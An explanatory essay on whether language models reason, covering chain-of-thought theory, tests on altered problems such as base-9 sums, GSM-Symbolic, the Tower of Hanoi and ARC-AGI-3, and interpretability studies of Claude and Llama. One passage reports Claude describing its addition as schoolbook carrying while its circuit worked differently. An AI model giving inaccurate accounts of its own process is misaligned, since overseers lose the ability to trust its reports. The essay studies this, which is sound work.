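Writing out intermediate steps gives a model no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why it helps. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit to how training text is organised. Documents tend to cover a few closely related things. An encyclopaedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages describe it as the climate of France's capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections it has seen often instead of one it has rarely seen.

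Here is a version with three variables. Let *A* be whether a town is on the coast, *B* whether its winters are mild, and *C* whether palm trees grow there. Suppose that travel guides mention *A* and *B* together, gardening books mention *B* and *C* together, and no text mentions *A* and *C* together. The guides show that 80 percent of coastal towns have mild winters, compared with 30 percent of inland towns. The gardening books show that palms grow in 90 percent of towns with mild winters and 10 percent of the others. If the coast affects palms only through the winters, then

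P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) × P(*B* | *A*), summed over the values of *B*.

For a coastal town this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for an inland town 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. No training document mentions the coast and palms together, so a model that has to answer at once tends to give the overall frequency of palms for both kinds of town, which is 54 percent if half of all towns are coastal. A model that first writes down whether the winters are mild gets 74 percent for coastal towns and 34 percent for inland ones when it averages over many attempts.

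Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate variables reduces this kind of error in a simplified case, a chain in which only neighbouring variables appear together. They then trained small transformers on strings of values such as "X42=1", generated from networks of 100 linked variables. Each string listed a few variables in random order, and some pairs never appeared together. When the variables in a string influenced one another, the models estimated the relationships between these unseen pairs better by first generating intermediate variables, even if they had to choose them themselves. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, and intermediate steps gave little advantage when nearly all the variables appeared in every string. When variables were grouped regardless of which ones influenced each other, the models had no reliable relationships to reason through.

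The strings contained no human reasoning, and their random order didn't show how to get from one variable to another. So at least one simple form of step-by-step inference can come from how the data are arranged. This counts against a strong claim that reasoning comes from the human thought in training data. But it doesn't show that reasoning comes from scale, because the same network with the same amount of training failed when the groupings were wrong. The experiment also didn't cover much of what people mean by reasoning, such as using abstract principles or finding a proof.

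### How far to trust the rankings

Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that they may have missed rare documents on which the models depended heavily. They think this is unlikely for simple subtraction and multiplication. Their best evidence is that, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that ranked outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps. The larger model's result of zero is also less clear than it seems. Of seven passages found to contain the answer to one of its steps, four ranked in the top 0.02 percent, though no combination of them gave a full answer.

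The calculation also left out the attention layers and the post-training data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to post-training, using worked solutions written by a stronger model. Both Command R models were from 2024, and the tasks were easy even then. Today's reasoning models have usually also had extensive reinforcement learning, and a ranking of pretraining documents can't show what that added.

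To check that documents with high influence scores matter, Ruis and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions. Its accuracy was 38 percent when they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and 57 percent when they removed 2,000 at random. This supports the method, but only for a small dataset used after pretraining.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar check on pretraining itself. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction, or the sentences that supported a particular fact, and trained small models with and without them. They then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences, using questions that only the model trained on the full text got right. For one construction, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. The figure was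 at most 30 percent for "himself" and similar words, though a keyword search found such sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 percent. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France when the question was about France's capital.

So even if an answer doesn't appear in the top 500 documents, documents containing it may still have had an effect. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more reliable because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both, but it could still mislead if influence functions are worse at finding the sources of reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test whether they are. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adds that, for neural networks, an influence score is better read as how the model responds when a sentence is given more weight, rather than as a prediction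 of what would happen if the model were retrained without that sentence.

### Adding documents instead of tracing them

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the training data and observing the effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters, with synthetic mathematics problems. The training solutions had at most ten steps, but the model could then solve some harder problems, including one that needed eleven. The extension is small, but it means the model was not just repeating whole solutions.

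*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) varied the mix of worked mathematical reasoning and general mathematical web pages in the training text of a 150-million-parameter model. The model's prediction error on school mathematics problems was lowest when worked reasoning made up 20 percent of the mix, and almost as low at 10 percent. Introducing worked reasoning later in training made the results worse. The kind of text affected the results even with the model's size and the total amount of training held fixed, as the human-text account predicts.

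The documents don't have to show the method in use. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, 2025) trained models on the source code of procedures and found that the models could learn to carry out the procedures from the code alone, though less reliably than when the code was in the prompt. So a model may be able to learn from something like the JavaScript slope function without seeing it run. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), models that had learned invented algorithms only in Python could also use them in other programming languages.

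## What happens when familiar problems are altered

A model that has learned a method from its training text should be able to use it on problems the text never mentions. Researchers test this by taking problems that models solve well and changing what makes them familiar, but not the reasoning they require. If accuracy holds, the model probably has a general method. If accuracy falls, the model was relying at least partly on having seen similar problems, provided that the altered problems are no harder and the model understood the change.

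### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task, the simplest of which was adding two-digit numbers. In ordinary base 10, the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and there is no digit 9, so the procedure for adding is the same except that one carries at nine instead of ten. When 27 and 62 are added in base 9, the 7 and 2 make nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89. A model that can apply the procedure should cope with either base, while one that has mostly memorised sums will tend to answer 89.

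A wrong answer might also mean that the model had ignored the instruction about the base. To check, Wu and colleagues asked separately which number follows a given one (in base 9, for example, 30 comes straight after 28). GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, got 90 percent of these questions right in base 9, so it usually understood the change. It did much worse on the sums themselves, as these percentages of correct answers show:

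| Base | Answering at once | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. The human-text account predicts this, since accuracy should fall under rules that people seldom write about. The reproduction view could explain it as memory of sums in the more common bases, but the last column is harder to explain that way. People rarely write out sums in base 9, and sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand test questions, yet GPT-4 got 88 percent of them right.

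Wu and colleagues also see a sign of memorisation in GPT-4's results on longer numbers. When the sums went from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98 to 83 percent in base 10 and from 39 to 15 percent in base 9. But independent errors in each digit could produce the steeper fall in base 9. GPT-4 got 38.6 percent of the two-digit sums right in that base. If its errors were independent, doubling the number of digits should reduce this to about 38.6 percent of 38.6 percent, or 14.9 percent, and it scored 14.6 percent.

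The size of the drop varied a lot between tasks. When the researchers rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99 to 83 percent. When they asked GPT-4 what a program would do in an invented version of Python that numbers items from 1 instead of 0, accuracy fell from 74 to 25 percent. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. Accuracy fell from 88 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent that guessing would give.

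It is hard to make sure that an altered task is no harder than the original. Sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10. One musical task was to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key, and many musicians would recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also found that models which did well on an ordinary task usually did well on its altered version, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. They conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

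Larger models don't always do better on this kind of test, contrary to what the scale account implies. *Reasoning or Reciting?* cites work by McKenzie and colleagues on tasks that contradict what the training text usually contains. On some of these tasks, models trained with more computation did worse, apparently because they followed their training text more closely than the instructions.

### New numbers and useless details

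School mathematics problems can be changed in smaller ways. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned each question into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting questions. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that required further steps, and another version by adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

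The kiwi problem is the best-known example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | An irrelevant clause |
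|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues take these percentages as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The second column is weak evidence for this. GPT-4o scored the same on the new versions as on the originals, and the drops in the other models may partly be chance. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, the choice of questions alone gives its score a margin of error of about four points either way. Ivanova and colleagues raised a similar objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their own results are not statistically significant under the objectors' assumptions. The new versions also had slightly more three-digit answers.

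The drop caused by irrelevant clauses is too large to dismiss in this way. It also persisted when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the useless detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to turn every statement into an operation because their training problems contained only necessary information. At least in their written working, the two models in the kiwi example calculated Sunday's 88 and included it in the total, but they misjudged what the five small kiwis had to do with the question. A pupil who has done hundreds of exercises in which every number matters might make the same mistake.

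Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, and mentions that the buyers plan to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful reader would probably ignore the donation but might wonder why it was mentioned.

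### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 a group at Apple that included several of the people behind GSM-Symbolic made problems longer rather than less familiar. One problem they used was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767, although the rule for choosing a move stays the same.

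In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better on easy puzzles, but worse on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost nothing for both. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

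Critics replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Lawsen (2025) makes two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. One is that the models scored zero for failing to solve the larger river-crossing puzzles, which had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

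The other objection is that some answers were too long for the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a full list for 15 discs needs some 328,000. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could recall it without working anything out.

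The token limit cannot explain where the collapse began. A twelve-disc solution fits within 64,000 tokens, but most of the models failed before nine discs, and a nine-disc solution should take only about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to stop, quoting one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". That would explain the lists that were cut short but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that, in the ten-disc puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal or mistaken move after about a hundred correct ones.

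A constant error rate doesn't explain the collapse either. If a model solves the five-disc puzzle 97 percent of the time and each move is equally likely to go wrong, it should still solve the eight-disc puzzle about 78 percent of the time. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, but with eight or more, almost none of the solutions it tried out in its chain of thought were correct. So either individual moves must have become less reliable in the longer puzzles, or the model must have changed its approach. Since supplying the procedure made no difference, the model seems to have had trouble carrying out a long procedure accurately rather than discovering one.

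The strongest surviving result comes from a short puzzle. River crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, well within any output limit, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of this puzzle in training, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is common on the web. Scarcity may not be the whole explanation, because the puzzle is a variant of the well-known missionaries and cannibals problem. River crossing also offers more choices at each step than the Tower of Hanoi, so a solver has to look ahead instead of repeating a rule. These results show that some reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at planning and at long, exact work, but they don't establish the fundamental barrier that *The Illusion of Thinking* suggests.

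### Extrapolating from the training text

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data these models were trained on, so it is difficult to say how unfamiliar any puzzle was to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where the experimenters control all the data. They changed one thing at a time: the task, the length of the problem, or the format of the question. Chain-of-thought reasoning worked on problems like those in training and broke down as the problems became less similar to them. The paper calls this reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of cases that the training data cover.

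Control over the training data is the experiment's great advantage, but it also limits conclusions about commercial models. A model trained only on a set of artificial tasks has nothing else to draw on for a new task, whereas the data of a model trained on much of the web may include a similar method from another subject. The experiment supports the view that reasoning depends on the content of the training data, but it is less informative about how far a model trained on very broad data can generalize.

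Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use evidence from altered problems to argue that extrapolation directed by the prompt lets language models understand knowledge, but that the models can't apply it in a setting where the relevant generalisation is missing. The distinction comes from a scheme that educators use to rank mental tasks, in which remembering comes first, then understanding, then applying. A student who can explain what a verb is and pick one out of a sentence has understood. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an undescribed language has applied that knowledge, because nobody has told the linguist which words belong together.

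The base 9 results fit this account well, since worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39 to 88 percent. The results on the renamed version of the block-stacking puzzle from Kambhampati's group also fit it well. GPT-4 solved none of those puzzles without an example and 2 percent with one.

The position is hard to refute, however. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that success counts as application only if neither memory nor extrapolation guided by the prompt could explain it. Unless they specify in advance how far extrapolation can reach, they can attribute almost any success to it. A clear test would need problems without examples or instructions, whose rules appear nowhere in the training text.

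### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, has tried to build such problems. In the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same unstated rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one helps little with the next. The puzzles need only basic notions such as objects and counting, so schooling and specialist knowledge give little advantage.

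ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player isn't told how to play or what the goal is, and has to discover both by trying things. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores. It had about 500 members of the public play, and people solved every game. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so trying possibilities at random earns little.

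The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent, ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can see. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent.

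The two harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and the model must write down anything it will need later. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had argued that the official set-up made the company's models look worse than they were. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every time, and eventually it could no longer see its oldest moves either. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also support it.

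The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the early coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still a very large gain in a matter of months. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Keeping track of what it had learned apparently helped Astra more than thinking harder about each move.

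Astra's notes partly show how it played. It recorded where objects were and how they affected one another in a shorthand it invented for each game, then used the same shorthand to write plans, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 before retracting another to length 2. Mitchell warned that a written chain of thought may play no part in a model's reasoning, but in the standard harness these notes were one of the few ways Astra could carry what it had discovered into later moves.

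This result is very hard to explain on the crude reproduction view. Astra had no text from which to copy the rules of an unpublished game, and with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. The result also looks a lot like what Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call applying, since nobody supplied examples or pointed out the relevant generalisation. They could answer that people have written a great deal about how to explore a game and test a guess, and that developers can train models on the public games and others like them. They would then be conceding that the model can use general methods in new settings, and disputing only where those methods came from. A supporter of the human-text account could readily accept that answer.

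Supporters of the scale account can also cite the result as support, but the scores don't show how much of it is due to size and how much to data and further training. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most problems outside a test.

### What human errors imply

People who can reason often do worse on an altered problem than on the original, so a model's errors on altered problems don't alone show that it can't reason. Most adults would be slower and less accurate at arithmetic in base 9, and few could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Even on the ordinary block-stacking puzzle, people failed 22 percent of the time, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

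Wu and colleagues reply with a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they manage on a given occasion. They suggest that people have the competence to handle altered rules and would show it if they had enough time to work and revise. This is a hypothesis, and they didn't test it on people. It is plausible for base 9, since anyone who can add could probably work out the answer on paper with enough time.

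The same distinction can keep us from underrating language models, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. If Astra had only played in the standard harness, a critic might have blamed its failures on poor reasoning, when many of them came from forgetting. But limits like this don't explain every failure. GPT-4 had room to write out its steps in base 9 and still got most of the sums wrong. Even with the sixteen worked examples, which helped it a lot, it scored about 11 points lower than in base 10.

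Errors are better evidence of how a system reasons than of whether it does. GPT-4 did better on logic problems when the premises were true in the real world, although their truth doesn't affect what follows from them. Psychologists have long known of a similar tendency in people, called belief bias, and they treat it as a fact about human reasoning. A model that subtracts the small kiwis when asked for the total judges relevance poorly, and one that fails only in rarely used number bases relies too much on familiar cases. Neither error shows that the model was merely repeating a stored answer when it got the original problem right.

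## What happens inside a model as it works out an answer

A test score, even on a carefully altered problem, doesn't show how the model got from the question to the answer. To find out, researchers examine the numbers inside the network while it works. Unlike the other two views, the reproduction view predicts that researchers will find no intermediate results that the answer depends on.

### How researchers find a circuit and test it

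A transformer processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and artificial neurons then process each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list to predict the next token. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation.

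Researchers can look for an intermediate result with a probe, a simple program that learns to guess something, such as the name of a US state, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows only a correlation, since the model may not use the name, just as Millière and Buckner's pond does not use the word that can be read from its ripples.

Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. Switching off a component shows whether the model needs it, but the damage can spoil an answer even if that component doesn't do the computation being studied. Patching is more informative. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If that component holds the intermediate result, the model should now give the specific wrong answer that the copied value implies, which a random disturbance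 would rarely produce.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic mapped circuits in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that approximates the model's neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They could then graph which features strengthened or weakened which others for a given prompt. The graph describes the substitute, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Claude itself. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

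### The capital of the state containing Dallas

When the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The graph showed that the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, rather than relying only on a memorised sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and the two groups together favoured "Austin". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

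Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers first gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though the new features had to be activated more strongly for places that weren't US states.

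The answer therefore depends on a value inside the network, as the second grade of reasoning requires. If the model had only looked up a stored sentence, there would have been no such value to swap. Using the result of one retrieval to decide what to retrieve next is already a simple inference, even if Kambhampati could describe the process as two retrievals in a row, each of a fact that people have written down many times.

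The same study found a longer-range example in rhyming verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. They found signs of such planning in only about half the poems they examined.

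Some of these features are also shared across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features each time. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the correct opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, which fits the scale account, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

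### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add the tens. The model's circuit instead works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and concludes that the total is near 92.
- The other path deals only with the last digits. It registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up that such a sum ends in 5.

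Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. The closest one to 92 is 95.

The model also uses its lookup of 6 and 9 outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number, the end minute, was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. A memorised string such as "36+59=95" couldn't explain these results.

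When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the model's circuit to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, whereas the circuit developed because it helped the model predict the right numbers. The explanation therefore imitates human text, but the method apparently doesn't, even though it developed through training on sums and answers that people wrote.

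This makes the strong human-text account less plausible for simple addition, though the circuit partly resembles human methods. Many people also know the single-digit sums by heart, and some check a bill by estimating the total and looking at the last digit. In this example, the model gave its explanation after it had answered. If it had written the carrying steps first, its answer could have depended on them.

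### Mechanisms that work on any content

The strongest evidence for a general method inside a language model comes from a very simple task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, two sequences that followed the same rule and asked it to complete a third. After "lamp river lamp" and "fog chair fog", for example, "stone cup" should continue with "stone". This rule is called ABA, and the alternative, ABB, would give "cup". The researchers chose the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. It got 95 percent right.

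They traced the work to three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers look back from the last word of each example to the word it repeats, and record that word's role in the pattern (A or B), largely regardless of which word it is. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then fetch the word that has this role in the unfinished sequence. The procedure resembles the way a computer program stores values in variables and looks them up.

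To separate a word's role from the word itself, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. When they copied the activations of the early heads from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the rule of the prompt the activations came from. They also found that the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when they switched off the heads they had identified. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, they had to switch off nearly every head in the model to get the same effect.

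Yang and colleagues consider these results "strikingly at odds" with the idea that language models are stochastic parrots or engines for approximate retrieval. The results do conflict with that idea for this task, but the task is simple enough that psychologists have used similar sequences to study seven-month-old infants, so it doesn't tell us much about proofs or plans. The heads also retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this imperfect abstraction might explain why models reason better about some content than about other content, as GPT-4 did when the premises of a logic problem were true.

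Learning such a mechanism requires neither human text nor a very large network. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks with the design of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, only on artificial ABA and ABB sequences. They then swapped the internal representations of the two roles and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never changed in networks trained on 200 examples and always changed in those trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it changed 5 percent of the time when the training data contained two rules and 95 percent of the time when they contained ten.

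The networks trained on less varied data often did just as well on ordinary test questions. In one version, every token appeared in only one role during training. The networks learned which tokens belonged where and scored close to 100 percent, but the swap had almost no effect. So a network can score highly by using a shortcut when the training data make one possible.

Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data matters most. They got similar results with altered transformers and even with a much simpler kind of network. Scale also matters, since it includes the number of examples, and networks with small vocabularies developed the mechanism after much longer training. The artificially trained networks applied the rule differently from Llama, so the experiment reproduces only the first part of the mechanism that Yang and colleagues found, but it shows that this part did not have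 to come from human thought.

### A shared workspace

Anthropic's researchers have since looked for something broader than a circuit for one task. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain has a "global workspace", a small store of information that many separate processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has developed something with a similar function.

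They calculated, for every token in the model's vocabulary, which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average over a thousand texts. These directions let them identify words the model is disposed to use, even if it is not about to write them. They call the part of the activations built from a few of these directions the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", readings of the model's internal activity went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

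That reading shows only a correlation, but the researchers also intervened. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, the model named rugby. They then split the model's representations of many concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part. Yet the inside part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the representation.

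According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall France's capital, currency or continent. With the J-space blocked, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. This suggests that fluent writing and multi-step reasoning depend on partly separate processes, which would be evidence against the idea that the reasoning is only fluent writing.

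The method searches for directions linked to words, mostly single tokens, so it would miss any reasoning that had no such link. Its results therefore do not establish that the model reasons in human language, as Rothschild's account might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to the brain is partial. In the brain, the workspace involves signals that loop back between regions, whereas in the model information passes through the layers once for each token. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

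### Rules of thumb

Other studies have found less orderly methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four models, including Llama 3 8B, answer problems such as 226 − 68. They found neurons that each follow a crude rule. One becomes active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule identifies 158, but enough of them raise its probability to make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

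About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance, and 91 percent of them fitted a rule the researchers could describe. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

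Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. Claude adds 36 and 59 in much the same way, by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit to identify the answer. Such methods can handle sums that weren't in the training data, but they don't guarantee a correct result, which may help explain why models make arithmetic mistakes that a calculator wouldn't.

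The method a model uses may partly reflect how numbers are split into tokens. Llama 3 treats any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits into the columns that schoolbook arithmetic depends on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one token per digit might use a different method. They also studied how the rules developed in Pythia, a model whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The rules built up gradually from early in training, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

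### Orbits without gravity

Supporters of the scale account argue that a network which has to predict well enough will eventually learn the process behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, without any text, until it predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned Newton's law, under which the force depends on the masses and falls with the square of the distance, those few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force.

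The model predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities. Networks trained on Othello had a similar weakness. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

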